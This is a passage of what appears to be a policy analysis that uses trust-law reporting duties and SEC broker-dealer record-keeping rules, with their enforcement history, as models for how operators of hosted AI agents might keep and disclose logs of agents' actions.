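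A clause in the trust instrument can also weaken the rule. In *All doubts are resolved against the trustee*, Rounds describes Kohlhausen v. Baxendale, a 2018 Texas appeal about a trustee who had died and left few records. The beneficiaries' side alleged self-dealing, and the trustee's estate successfully relied on a clause that excused the trustee from liability. Under § 1008 of the Uniform Trust Code, no such clause can excuse bad faith or reckless indifference to the beneficiaries' interests, but someone still has to prove one or the other, and missing books make that harder. An operator's standard terms could contain a similar clause.

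### Why a trustee would want to report

Disclosure also benefits trustees because it can shorten the time a beneficiary has to sue. Under § 1005 of the Uniform Trust Code, a beneficiary has one year to sue after the trustee sends a report that adequately discloses a possible claim and states the deadline. A report is adequate if it contains enough for the beneficiary to know of the claim or to realise that they should ask questions. Without such a report, the beneficiary has five years, starting only when the trustee leaves office, the beneficiary's interest ends or the trust ends, whichever happens first.

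Suppose a trustee makes a doubtful payment in the second year of a 30-year trust and stays in office throughout. If the next annual report properly discloses the payment, the risk of a lawsuit ends by about the fourth year. Without that disclosure, the beneficiary may be able to sue in year 34.

States have changed the lengths of these periods but kept the basic rule. The long period is six years in the Maine Legislature's *Limitation of action against trustee*, while the Utah Legislature's *Limitation of action against trustee* (2025) cuts the short one to six months. McLane Middleton, a New Hampshire law firm, warns in its *Probate Litigation Quiz* that a trustee in that state who discloses the problem but forgets to mention the deadline remains open to suit more or less indefinitely. The model Code's drafters also thought that the one-year period shouldn't run against a beneficiary who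 had waived reports, so persuading beneficiaries to waive them doesn't help a trustee on this point.

A trustee may still have to provide an accounting after the deadline to sue for damages has passed. In 2021, a Texas appeals court found no authority for the argument that a time limit on damages claims also prevents beneficiaries from demanding an accounting, according to JD Supra's *Who Has The Duty To Prepare An Accounting When The Trustee Dies*.

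The Code sets no retention period, but these rules affect how long a trustee keeps records. Faegre Drinker advises keeping records for as long as the trustee may be liable, so a trustee who reports well can safely discard files much sooner. The New York court in the 2017 case added that fiduciaries should keep any written releases they obtain and a record of what they disclosed to get them.

A similar bargain could work for operators. At present, an operator that deletes its log after 30 days loses little, since few laws penalise the deletion. Suppose a short period for complaints began only when the operator sent the owner a monthly statement of purchases, messages and changed settings. The operator would then have a reason to write the statement clearly. Attaching 10,000 lines of tool calls with an unauthorised order somewhere in the middle wouldn't satisfy the test, because most owners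 would have no reason to notice the order. But even a clear monthly e-mail may go unread, and six months is not very long for a consumer to discover that an agent has renewed the wrong subscription.

### Who reports when several people share the work

Under § 807, trustees can delegate any task that a prudent trustee with similar skills would. The trustee must take care in choosing the agent, setting the terms of the job and periodically reviewing the agent's performance. A trustee who does all of this isn't liable for the agent's actions. The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation. The drafters thought a family member acting as trustee might suitably delegate even some reporting duties, though a professional trust company shouldn't need the help.

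A family trustee who lets a hosted AI agent pay a trust's bills must still keep adequate records. Like the daughter in Florida who pays her father's bills, the trustee needs a copy of any log that the operator soon deletes. The trustee also needs it for the periodic reviews. If the operator counts as the trustee's agent, it must take care to follow the terms of the job, but it probably has to keep detailed logs only if the trustee included that duty in those terms.

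In a directed trust, the settlor gives someone other than the trustee, called a trust director, the power to tell the trustee what to do, typically about investments. The Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2017 sets out the duties of both. Sixteen states had enacted it by 2023, according to the D.C. Council's *Uniform Directed Trust Act of 2023* (2023). The drafters' comments, which the Maine Legislature printed with its version of the bill, explain that the director owes essentially the same fiduciary duties as a trustee would. The trustee must take reasonable steps to carry out a direction and isn't liable for doing so, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

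Under § 10 of the Act, a trust director and a trustee must give each other information reasonably related to both their jobs. They must do so when asked, and also unasked when the other needs to know. The drafters illustrate the need for this duty with Shelton v. Tamposi, a 2013 New Hampshire case. The trustee decided on payments to beneficiaries, but a director controlled the investments, and the trustee couldn't sell any to raise cash for a payment. Under the Act, the director would have had to tell the trustee how the investments affected the trust's cash, and the trustee would have had to tell the director how much cash the payments required. Either can rely on information from the other unless doing so would be wilful misconduct.

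Neither the trustee nor the director has to monitor the other, or warn a beneficiary that it would have chosen differently. The trustee must still send the beneficiaries reports and answer their reasonable questions. Under the Maine Legislature's text, a report by either can also start the short limitation period for claims against the director, if the report fairly discloses what the director did.

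This separates blame for a decision from the duty to report it, which is useful for the chain of companies behind an AI agent. On the same principle, a model developer that replaced the model inside a running agent would have to tell the operator without being asked, and the operator would have to pass on whatever the owner needed to supervise the agent. When a brokerage uses a hosted agent, much would depend on who chooses the trades. If the brokerage chooses them and the agent enters them, the operator resembles the delegate under § 807, and its duties depend largely on its contract. If the agent chooses the trades and the brokerage only executes them, the operator looks more like a trust director, and the clients have a better argument that the operator should answer to them directly.

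### How far the comparison works for an AI agent

A trustee owns the trust property, while an AI agent usually has only a password or an access token. That difference doesn't by itself rule out a trustee's duties, because a trust director owes them without holding title to anything. The director has power over someone else's property, and so does an operator's AI agent when it can spend from the owner's card. But a director accepts a role in an existing trust. An owner who connects an agent to a shopping account hasn't put anything in trust, and an operator that uses the same click-through contract with millions of customers probably hasn't accepted such a role.

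Agents' discretion varies even more. An agent that reorders a particular brand of printer ink decides almost nothing, while one told to book a good hotel for under $200 has to choose one for the owner. The case for trustee-like duties is strongest when the operator holds the owner's money in a separate balance and the agent decides how to spend it. If the operator may mix that money with its own, a court might instead treat the balance as an ordinary debt.

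The mandatory information duties in § 105, which a trust instrument can't remove, don't apply to revocable trusts, in which the settlor can take the property back at any time. Under the Maine Legislature's *Duty to inform and report*, the trustee of a revocable trust owes the duty to inform only to the settlor while the settlor is alive. A shopper who can disconnect an AI agent at any time is closer to that settlor than to the beneficiary of an irrevocable trust. But the law treats such settlors as able to look after themselves, perhaps because they wrote the terms, and the shopper didn't write the operator's terms. A brokerage's clients, who neither chose the operator nor agreed to its terms, are much closer to the people whom the mandatory duties protect.

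When the agent has only credentials, a court could start the accounting with each purchase that the shop or the bank attributes to the agent. Charging the operator with the full $5,000 limit on a card would make no sense, because the owner still has the money. If the shop has records of 12 orders and the operator can connect only 11 of them to an instruction, the operator would have to explain the twelfth or refund it. Somebody else could still check the total, which is the most valuable feature of a trustee's accounting. This works only if the shop can tell the agent's orders from the owner's, which is often impossible when both use the same login.

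Under § 1013 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee can give an outsider a short certification of the trust instead of the full instrument. The trust's terms can't take away the Code's protection for people who deal with a trustee. A comparable certificate might let a shop confirm that an AI agent may search but not buy, without seeing the rest of the chat.

Acts that move no money are harder to account for. Suppose an owner asks an AI agent to draft a letter ending an office lease, and the agent sends it to the landlord. The duty to keep records of a trust's "administration" is broad enough to cover the letter, and the fact that it was sent is surely a material one that a beneficiary would need to know. But the annual report covers mainly assets, liabilities and payments, so it could easily omit the letter.

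A presumption against the record-keeper could settle whether the owner approved the letter, but it couldn't establish the damage. Under § 1002, a trustee who commits a breach owes the greater of the amount needed to restore the trust's value and the profit the trustee made. For the lost lease, the owner could point to the cost of moving and the higher rent on another office. If the agent had e-mailed a confidential file to the wrong person, the owner might be unable to put a figure on the loss. Courts have other powers over trustees, such as ordering an accounting, reducing their pay or removing them, but having to refund one month's subscription would hardly deter an operator.

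An accounting is also worse at detecting a missing message than a missing payment. If a trustee leaves a $4,000 payment out of the books, the account holds $4,000 less than the books show, and the beneficiary knows something is wrong. A message log has no balance to check, so if the operator leaves a message out, the owner may learn of it only when the recipient replies.

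## What must a broker-dealer keep, and who answers when another company holds the records?

Trust law mostly relies on the beneficiary to notice a problem and go to court, but American securities law relies much less on the customer. It specifies in detail which records brokerages must keep, including records of messages as well as money, and gives government examiners the right to read them. It also has a rule for brokerages whose records are on another company's computers, which makes it the closest existing model for a hosted AI agent.

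Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a broker is someone in the business of "effecting" securities transactions for other people. A dealer trades for its own account. Many firms do both, so they are called broker-dealers. According to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, the SEC has historically read "effecting" broadly. An AI company that earned a fee on each trade its agent placed for customers might therefore count as a broker, and the rules below would then apply to it directly.

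Section 17(a) of the 1934 Act, which Congress passed after the 1929 stock market crash, requires broker-dealers to keep whatever records the SEC prescribes in the public interest or to protect investors. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) dates the agency's two main record-keeping rules to 1940, though Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* gives 1935. The SEC wanted to standardise practice across the industry, and it says any prudent securities business would keep most of these records anyway. It argues that without a duty to preserve them, examiners couldn't tell whether a firm that kept none was obeying the law. New York's courts gave a similar reason for holding missing records against fiduciaries, but they could do so only once somebody had sued, whereas under the SEC's rules a missing record is itself a violation.

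### Who entered the order?

Rule 17a-3, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations), lists the records a firm must create. They include a blotter (a daily list of every trade and payment), ledgers for each customer's account, copies of trade confirmations, customer complaints and job applications. Each office must also have a list of people who can explain its records without delay. A similar requirement would be useful for an AI agent's action log, which few outsiders could read unaided.

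The nearest equivalent to an action log is the order memorandum. A firm must write one for every order or other instruction to buy or sell a security, whether or not the trade happens. Suppose a customer phones to buy 100 shares at $50 or less, then calls back to reduce the order to 80. The memorandum might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Account | The customer's account number |
| Terms of the order | Buy 100 shares at $50 or less |
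| Changes or cancellation | Reduced to 80 shares |
| Time received | 10:02 |
| Time sent for execution | 10:05 |
| Price and time of execution | $49.80 at 10:06 |
| Employee responsible for the account | The customer's usual broker |
| Anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer | The assistant who answered the phone |
| Firm's own discretion | No, the customer chose the trade |

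This record keeps the instruction, the person and the result together, so an examiner can check that the firm respected the price limit and sent the order promptly, and can find out whom to question. The scattered records in the dispute over the shirt did not link these three things.

The memorandum must identify who entered the order, with two exceptions. If customers type in their own orders, the firm need only note that they did. If the firm's software has no space for a second person's name, the memorandum can leave it out, but the firm must produce a separate record of that person's identity when a regulator asks.

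If a customer gives an AI agent the login to a brokerage account, the firm will probably record that the customer entered the agent's orders, because the login is the customer's. The field for who entered an order covers any other "person", but the rule doesn't tell the firm to ask whether software placed the order.

Rule 17a-3 also requires something close to an authority record. When a firm chooses trades for a customer, it must mark those orders as discretionary and keep a record with the dated signatures of the customer and of each "natural person" who received the authority. Software can't sign, so a brokerage that let an AI agent choose trades would presumably still need a named employee to accept responsibility for the trades.

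### How long the firm must keep its records

Rule 17a-4 sets the retention periods, which the eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* gives in full. The main ones are:

| Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Blotters, ledgers, customer account ledgers, the record of where securities are | Six years |
| Order memoranda, confirmations, business communications, written agreements, powers of attorney | Three years |
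| Terms for opening and maintaining an account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals, with every revision | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm and any successor |

The firm must keep the records listed in the first two rows in an easily accessible place for the first two years. The SEC defends the longer periods on the grounds that regulators have limited budgets and examine each firm only occasionally, so the evidence has to last until an examination.

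A firm must keep the blotter for six years but can discard an order memorandum after three. In year five, an examiner could see that the account bought 80 shares but might not be able to find out who entered the order or on what terms. In a dispute about authority, those details matter more than the record of the purchase. An AI law based on these rules should therefore require the instruction to be kept for at least as long as the purchase record.

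FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, sets a default retention period for the records its rules require. Under its Rule 4511, members must keep these records for six years if no other period applies, in a format that satisfies the SEC's Rule 17a-4. A default like this would also suit records of an AI agent's cloud sessions.

A firm that leaves the business must keep its existing records for the rest of the required retention period. A similar duty would matter for AI start-ups, which may well close or change hands before a customer discovers a problem.

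Rule 17a-4 also covers records that depend on software. A firm must keep its reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts for 18 months, or be able to regenerate them promptly. If it has changed its computer system in the meantime, it must explain each change that affected the reports. If it can't reproduce a report at all, it must give regulators the parameters it used. An operator that has replaced the model inside an agent has a similar problem, because it can't rerun last month's task and expect the same result. A record of the old model and settings may be the best substitute.

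### Messages as well as money

Brokerages must keep the originals of all communications they receive, and copies of all those they send, that relate to the firm's "business as such". This includes internal memoranda and any approvals of the messages. These records can sometimes reveal that a message is missing, which a trustee's accounts can't. When two brokerages correspond, each must keep its own copy, so an examiner can compare the files and find a message that one of them left out. But when a brokerage writes to a customer, the only other copy may be in the customer's inbox.

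The phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961, and Sidley notes that the SEC has never defined it. The agency said in 2001 that whether a firm must keep a message depends on its content and audience, not on whether it is on paper or electronic. Arete Wealth Management, a brokerage, argued that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague and that the rule didn't cover some texts about outside sales and compliance. Diamond and Sheridan report that a federal court in Illinois rejected both arguments in February 2026. The phrase is so broad that many firms have failed to keep messages it covers, often at great expense, and lawyers now disagree about whether it covers what employees type into an AI system.

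### How electronic storage works

Examiners can demand prompt, legible and complete copies of any required record, and a firm with electronic records must be ready to provide them immediately. Until 2022, a firm that stored records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). The SEC then gave firms the option of using an ordinary database with an audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must contain enough information to recreate the original record.

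Suppose an employee tries to change "buy 80" to "buy 800" after the trade. WORM storage prevents the employee from overwriting the original entry. A database with an audit trail allows the change but records the old figure, the time and the employee's name. An examiner can recover the original entry either way. But if the employee had typed "buy 800" by mistake in the first place, the original entry would be wrong in both systems.

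Whichever format the firm chooses, its system must automatically check that it stores records completely and accurately. The system must also have a backup or something equivalent, and be able to export records in both a form people can read and one software can use.

An audit-trail system is probably much cheaper than a WORM system. The SEC puts the annual cost of a WORM system at $1.2 million, against $120,000 for an audit-trail system at a large broker-dealer and $12,000 at a small one. The WORM figure comes from a petition by trade associations that wanted the rule changed, so it may be too high, but it would have to be ten times too high for the two systems to cost the same at a large broker-dealer.

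Before 2022, every broker-dealer with electronic records needed an outside party that had access to them and promised to produce them if the firm didn't. A firm can now appoint one of its own senior executives instead. In a filing with the body that examines the firm, the executive or outside party promises to provide information and download records if the firm fails to. An executive can name up to two officers and three specialists to help but remains responsible for the promise.

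The drawback of the change is that an executive is less independent of the firm than an outsider would be, though easier to find and more powerful inside it. A dishonest firm might deliberately choose an executive who would not act independently.

### When another company holds the records

A company that stores or prepares a broker-dealer's records has its own duties under Rule 17a-4(i). The rule covers any outside service bureau, bank or other record-keeping service, including one that only owns the servers. The company must file a signed promise, called a third-party undertaking, with the SEC.

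In the standard version, the outside company accepts that the records belong to the broker-dealer and promises to surrender them promptly on request. It also promises to let the SEC examine them at any time during business hours and to give the SEC true, complete and current paper copies of any it requests. The SEC could therefore go straight to the outside company if the broker-dealer refused to cooperate. The outside company would also find it hard to withhold the records over unpaid bills, because they belong to the broker-dealer.

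In 2022 the SEC added a milder version, mainly for cloud providers. A broker-dealer can use it only if it has "independent access", meaning it can regularly reach the records without the host's help, show them to examiners and supply copies. The host still acknowledges that the records belong to the broker-dealer, but it doesn't have to produce copies itself. It promises to help the SEC examine, download or transfer the records "within its ability", and not to interfere. This is more realistic for a cloud company, which may be storing encrypted files it can't read. The host makes the same promise to a trustee appointed to liquidate the broker-dealer, so the records remain accessible after the business fails.

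Neither version shifts responsibility away from the brokerage. Under Rule 17a-4(i)(2), an agreement with an outside company doesn't relieve the firm of its duty to prepare and maintain the records. The same is true under Rule 17a-3 when a small brokerage passes its trades to a larger clearing firm to settle. The small firm doesn't have to duplicate the clearing firm's records of those trades, but it is still responsible for their accuracy and preservation.

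If a brokerage used a hosted AI agent whose log counted as a required record, the operator would fit this rule quite well, because the rule covers records that an outside service "prepared or maintained" and an operator does both. The operator would probably prefer the milder undertaking, but the brokerage might not have independent access to the log for long enough. The brokerage must keep an order memorandum for three years, while OpenAI's compliance log lasts 30 days. It would have to copy the log into its own archive every month, and would itself be responsible for any month it missed.

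Operators would also have trouble promising "complete" copies, as the standard undertaking requires. An operator whose exports leave things out, as Anthropic's transcripts do, would have to change the exports or keep a fuller version for regulators. Ownership is another difficulty. A brokerage's e-mails clearly belong to the brokerage, but a log of an agent's work may also contain the operator's system prompt, and few operators would want to sign a statement that such a log is the customer's property.

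### Should the SEC abolish the undertaking?

SIFMA, the main trade association for American brokerages, investment banks and asset managers, wants the SEC to drop the third-party undertaking. *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), SIFMA's letter to the SEC's chairman, argues that the requirement discourages firms from adopting secure modern technology and that some cloud providers refuse to sign. A brokerage may then have to reject a better or safer service. On this view, the undertaking adds little because the brokerage would still owe the SEC all the records without it.

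Cloud providers that refuse to sign an undertaking are probably worried about what they would be promising a regulator and whether they could deliver it. The paperwork can't be the main obstacle, because the SEC estimates that a provider needs 100 hours, once, to review and sign the milder undertaking, which is trivial for a company of that size.

The best reason to keep the undertaking is that the brokerage's own duty is least useful when the brokerage has collapsed or is hiding something. The SEC has no contract with the host. It could issue a subpoena in a formal investigation, but that is slower than relying on a promise already on file, and a liquidation trustee may need customers' account records within days. The milder version also responded directly to the problem SIFMA describes, and it requires little more than cooperation.

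The rule for investment advisers gives SIFMA's position some support. Advisers recommend investments or manage portfolios for a fee, and SEC Rule 204-2 requires those registered with the agency to keep true, accurate and current records of that business. They must keep communications for five years, compared with three for broker-dealers, but the rule covers fewer communications, mainly written messages about advice, orders and the movement of clients' money. For electronic records, advisers need procedures that reasonably protect against loss and alteration. The rule requires neither WORM storage nor an audit trail, and a company that hosts an adviser's records files no undertaking. Regulators have supervised advisers on those terms for years, which suggests that they could supervise broker-dealers without the undertaking. But advisers usually leave their clients' securities with a bank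 or brokerage, so if an adviser fails, another regulated firm still has the record of what each client owns.

SIFMA's argument is fairly strong for a cloud company that only stores files the brokerage can access itself. It is much weaker for a hosted AI agent, because the operator also creates the log and may hold parts of it that the brokerage has never seen. If the SEC abolishes the undertaking for everyone, it will lose its only standing promise of access from these operators.

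The SEC may still change both rules. Its 2026 agenda includes proposals to loosen record-keeping rules for broker-dealers and advisers. *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026), from ICI, the trade body for investment funds, recommends changes to the adviser rule. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) predicted two record-keeping proposals in October, one of them to clarify or remove the "business as such" test. Neither proposal seems to have appeared by early December.

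### What the rules cost

US agencies must regularly estimate how much work their rules create. The SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) estimates that 3,298 broker-dealers together spend about 4.77 million hours a year complying with Rule 17a-4, plus $16.49 million on storage ($5,000 per firm). These figures cover preserving records. The SEC separately estimates the work of creating them under Rule 17a-3.

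The same notice puts the cost of staff time at $699 million, but it should be about $372 million with the new hours and the new wage. The SEC's calculation uses 9,983,015 hours, more than twice its new total, at $78 an hour, which would come to about $779 million. At $70 an hour, the result is $699 million, so somebody probably updated the wage in an old calculation without updating anything else. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2025), the SEC's follow-up notice that December, repeats the mistake.

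Most of the record-keeping work comes from retail customers. The SEC assumes that every broker-dealer spends 254 hours a year on the basic record-keeping duty, at a cost of about $20,000. It assumes that the 2,424 firms with retail customers each spend another 1,623 hours keeping records of the information they collect from those customers and give to them, for a total cost of about $146,000 per firm. The SEC calculates the 1,623 hours by assuming that the average firm handles 147,505 such records a year and spends about 40 seconds on each.

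These are staff assumptions and may be inaccurate, but they suggest that the cost of a similar rule for AI agents would depend mostly on how much time people had to spend on each record. An operator's software already creates a log entry for each tool call, and preserving it automatically should take far less than 40 seconds of anyone's time. Checking the entries or answering customers' questions about them would cost much more.

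### What the customer receives

The broker-dealer owes most of these records to regulators. According to the SEC, records covered by Rule 17a-4 are available only to examiners from the SEC, the states and the industry's self-regulatory bodies. A customer can't use the rule to demand an order memorandum or the firm's internal messages about a trade. The host promises to give the SEC access to the records and to return them to the broker-dealer, but it makes no promises to the customer.

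Customers receive some records, including trade confirmations and copies of their written agreements with the firm. Under Rule 17a-3, the firm must also send individual customers a copy of their account record within 30 days of opening the account and at least every three years after that. The record includes details such as their income, net worth and investment objectives, and the firm must prominently ask them to correct any mistakes. If their objectives change, the firm must send them the updated record within 30 days.

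The duty to send the account record applies only if the firm has had to judge, within the past three years, whether an investment suited the customer. People who choose all their own trades can therefore receive less information, presumably because the firm doesn't rely on their objectives when it executes an order. Applying that reasoning to AI agents would be risky. The shopper who wanted a shirt under $30 also thought they were making all the decisions, but still needed a record of how the agent interpreted the instructions.

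When a customer's address changes, the firm must send notice of the change to the old address within 30 days. A thief who has taken over the account and redirected the post can't easily intercept that letter. An operator could likewise write to the address it had on file before the change whenever somebody gives an AI agent permission to spend money or changes the e-mail address for its reports.

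## What has enforcement of the broker-dealer rules shown?

US regulators have fined brokerages over missing messages since at least 2002. The SEC's largest fines in these cases have grown from well under $2 million per firm to $125 million, and the agency has never needed to prove that a customer lost money.

### Backup tapes and slow answers

In 2002, the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and NASD (an industry regulator that later became part of FINRA) fined five firms $1.65 million each for failing to keep e-mail properly (SEC 2002). The firms were Deutsche Bank Securities, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Salomon Smith Barney and U.S. Bancorp Piper Jaffray. Some had copied e-mail to backup tapes in case of a disaster, then overwritten the tapes, often within a year, although the rules required them to keep e-mail for three years. Some relied on employees to save messages on their own computers,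 and sometimes wiped the hard drives when employees left.

The regulators came across the gaps in the firms' records while investigating other matters. They alleged no loss to customers. The fines went to the US Treasury and the two industry regulators, and each firm had 90 days to confirm in writing that it had set up a proper system.

The SEC's next two big cases were mainly about firms that had records and didn't hand them over. The agency suspected Banc of America Securities of trading in securities shortly before it published research on them. In November 2001, SEC staff asked for the e-mail of seven senior managers, and 15 months later they were still complaining to the firm's lawyers that it wasn't putting enough resources into the investigation. The SEC (2004) found that the firm had stalled, given wrong information about which documents existed, and failed to promptly produce an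 e-mail exchange about matters it knew were under investigation. The firm paid $10 million, then the SEC's largest fine for failing to produce documents, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). The SEC collected the fine while still investigating the trading, so it didn't have to prove that anyone had traded improperly or that a customer had been harmed.

Morgan Stanley paid $15 million in 2006 over its failures to produce e-mail, a third of it to NASD and the New York Stock Exchange. According to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Sued for Repeated E-Mail Production Failures* (2006), the agency began asking for e-mail in December 2000, but the firm didn't search its backup tapes properly until 2005. The firm had told the SEC that no tapes from 1999 survived, and when it began finding some in May 2004, it didn't tell the agency until late October. It had also told the SEC that it had stopped overwriting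 tapes, but it continued for almost two more years and destroyed at least 200,000 e-mails. The SEC's complaint concerned damage to two of its investigations, not to investors.

### Coleman v. Morgan Stanley

Unsearched tapes also affected a private lawsuit against Morgan Stanley. In 1998, a holding company owned by the financier Ronald Perelman sold its stake in Coleman, which makes camping equipment, to Sunbeam, largely in return for Sunbeam shares. The shares collapsed after an accounting fraud at Sunbeam came to light. The holding company sued Morgan Stanley, which had advised Sunbeam on the deal, accusing it of helping to conceal the fraud.

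Morgan Stanley certified that it had handed over the relevant e-mail when it still had tapes it hadn't searched. The Florida judge called this "an act of bad faith", according to Bank Systems & Technology, a trade magazine. As a penalty, she told the jury to treat it as established that Morgan Stanley had helped with the fraud. The jury had to decide only whether Perelman's company had relied on the deception and how much it had lost. In 2005 the jury awarded the company $1.45 billion.

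A Florida appeals court threw out the award in 2007 because the holding company hadn't proved its loss. It hadn't shown what the Sunbeam shares were really worth on the day it received them. Because of the missing e-mail, the company didn't have to prove Morgan Stanley's part in the fraud, but it still had to prove damages. The presumption against trustees with poor books doesn't establish damages either.

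### When customers received money

In two cases, customers received money, some of it without having to prove a loss. FINRA settled with Morgan Stanley in 2007 over the conduct of its former retail brokerage, Morgan Stanley DW. Customers had brought claims in arbitration, the private hearings that usually replace lawsuits against brokerages. The brokerage told them that the September 11, 2001 attack on the World Trade Center had destroyed all its earlier e-mail. In fact, it had restored millions of messages from tapes stored elsewhere, and it deleted many of them over the next few years.

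Morgan Stanley paid $12.5 million, of which $9.5 million went into a fund for these customers. A customer who had asked for e-mail and not received it could take a standard payment, which FINRA expected to be between $3,000 and $5,000. Or the customer could first demand any relevant messages that survived, then choose between the standard payment and an individual award of up to $20,000. The ABA Journal's *Morgan Stanley to Face Hundreds of Suits Over Withheld E-mail* reports that claimants' lawyers thought the fund inadequate and planned hundreds of lawsuits for punitive damages.

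FINRA took a similar approach to LPL Financial in 2013. LPL grew quickly but spent too little on its e-mail systems, which failed at least 35 times in about six years. While moving to a less expensive archive, the firm lost access to hundreds of millions of e-mails, 80 million of which became corrupted. According to FINRA's *LPL to Pay $9 Million for Systemic Email Failures*, LPL paid a $7.5 million fine and put $1.5 million into a fund for customers who had probably not received all the e-mail they were entitled to in their disputes. The standard payment was $3,000, and LPL had to add more if the fund ran out. A young AI company with fast-growing logs and high storage bills could easily make the same mistake of spending too little on its record systems.

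FINRA's 2016 cases were less directly connected to customer harm. It fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million, mainly for keeping electronic records in a format that allowed changes. Wells Fargo's companies paid $5.5 million, RBC's $3.5 million, SunTrust $1.5 million and LPL, again, $750,000, according to ThinkAdvisor (2016). Two of the Wells Fargo companies had stored some 350 million records in the wrong format. Three of the 12 firms had also failed to keep certain records, but FINRA didn't allege that anyone at the firms had altered a record.

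In 2022, the SEC began to accept ordinary databases with an audit trail. A firm whose database had a good audit trail would still have broken the rule in 2016, although the same system might be acceptable today. This is a reason for an AI logging law to require that any change to a record be detectable, and to let the operator choose the technology.

### Messages on personal phones

An office e-mail archive doesn't capture WhatsApp messages on employees' own phones. J.P. Morgan Securities admitted in December 2021 that its staff had often discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal e-mail from at least January 2018 to November 2020, and that it had kept none of these messages. Senior supervisors did this too, and didn't hide it within the firm. When the SEC asked for documents in other investigations, the firm often didn't search employees' phones. The firm paid $125 million, according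 to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021).

JPMorgan paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives and has its own record-keeping rules. The CFTC (2021) had asked for certain traders' communications while investigating their trading. It learned about the texts only because an outside party supplied its own copies.

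The SEC then opened investigations across the industry. Firms collected messages from the phones of a sample of bankers and traders, and the SEC (2022) found the same habit at all 16 firms it charged that September. The firms had failed to keep the great majority of these messages. On the same day, the CFTC (2022) penalised companies in the same 11 financial groups:

| Group | SEC penalty | CFTC penalty | Total |
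|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $125 million | $100 million | $225 million |
| Barclays, Citi, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, UBS (each) | $125 million | $75 million | $200 million |
| Nomura | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Jefferies | $50 million | $30 million | $80 million |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| All 11 groups | $1,110 million | $711 million | $1,821 million |

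Neither agency announced any finding that a customer had lost money. The SEC thought the missing messages had "likely" deprived it of evidence in various investigations.

Four of these firms were also among the five fined over e-mail in 2002. They were Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup Global Markets, which was then called Salomon Smith Barney. The SEC's part of each firm's new penalty was about 76 times its entire 2002 fine.

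The SEC's last big group of settlements came in January 2025, a week before the change of administration, and mostly concerned investment advisers. Nine advisers belonging to Blackstone, KKR, Apollo, Carlyle and TPG paid $48.5 million of the $63.1 million total. Three broker-dealers, Charles Schwab, Santander and PJT Partners, paid the remaining $14.6 million. PJT had reported its own violations and paid only $600,000, according to the SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025).

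SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today’s Communications Practices* puts the SEC's total at over $2.2 billion from more than 90 settlements. About half of that came from a single day in September 2022. The CFTC had imposed another $1.091 billion on 18 institutions by August 2023.

### When the vendor made the mistake

The case closest to that of a hosted AI agent is a smaller case, also against J.P. Morgan Securities. In 2016, the firm started a project to delete documents it no longer needed, some of them from the 1970s. Some files would not delete permanently, so in June 2019 the firm ran deletion tasks on e-mails from several periods, including early 2018. The 2018 e-mails were less than three years old, but the firm thought they were safe because the vendor that ran its archive had promised in writing that a setting would protect every message for 36 months.

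The vendor had never applied the setting to JPMorgan's retail banking e-mail. According to the law firm BakerHostetler (2023), the tasks erased about 47 million messages from some 8,700 mailboxes, but not those that JPMorgan had separately marked for preservation because of a legal dispute. The bank noticed the deletions in October 2019 and told the SEC in January 2020.

The SEC fined the brokerage $4 million in June 2023. NYU Law's database of enforcement actions lists the firm, not the vendor, as the defendant and records that the firm had reported itself. The firm had been unable to produce documents for eight SEC investigations and four by other regulators. Nobody could recover the messages, so the SEC called the effect on those investigations "unknown – and unknowable", as quoted in Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges*.

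Private litigants would probably have failed on the same facts. BakerHostetler explains that a US federal court can assume lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. An accident like this one doesn't meet that test. The SEC's rule therefore covers accidental loss, which is very common and which the courts' rule mostly doesn't cover. A consumer who relies on an AI agent has little remedy for such a loss.

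The case is also a warning for a brokerage that relies on an operator's logs, because a written assurance from the operator won't protect the brokerage from a fine. The brokerage could test the assurance by picking an old task at random every month and trying to retrieve its full record. The same test on the retail mailboxes might not have revealed the wrong setting, since the messages remained until the deletion ran. So the brokerage would also need to check the setting directly, or first try deleting a harmless test file.

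### Were the penalties fair?

SIFMA objects that the rules impose strict liability, so a firm is liable even if it took reasonable care, and that nobody can say exactly which messages concern a firm's "business as such". In its view, the $2.2 billion the SEC collected was for technical violations that harmed no investors. It notes that two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, complained that firms got no credit for trying to comply in good faith. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, has said that the cases didn't justify the staff time the agency spent on them, because investors weren't harmed.

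The usual reply is that missing records hide misconduct from the people whose job is to find it. JPMorgan acknowledged in 2021 that its record-keeping failures had delayed the SEC's access to evidence and in some instances destroyed it. If the texts are gone, the absence of proven harm to investors isn't very informative, since some of the proof would have been in them. Requiring proof of harm would also reward the firms that destroyed the most records.

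That reply is a good defence of the duty but not of the amounts. Eight large groups each paid the SEC exactly $125 million, the same as JPMorgan had paid the year before. Their employees probably hadn't sent equally many or equally important messages, so the amount looks more like a standard penalty for a big bank.

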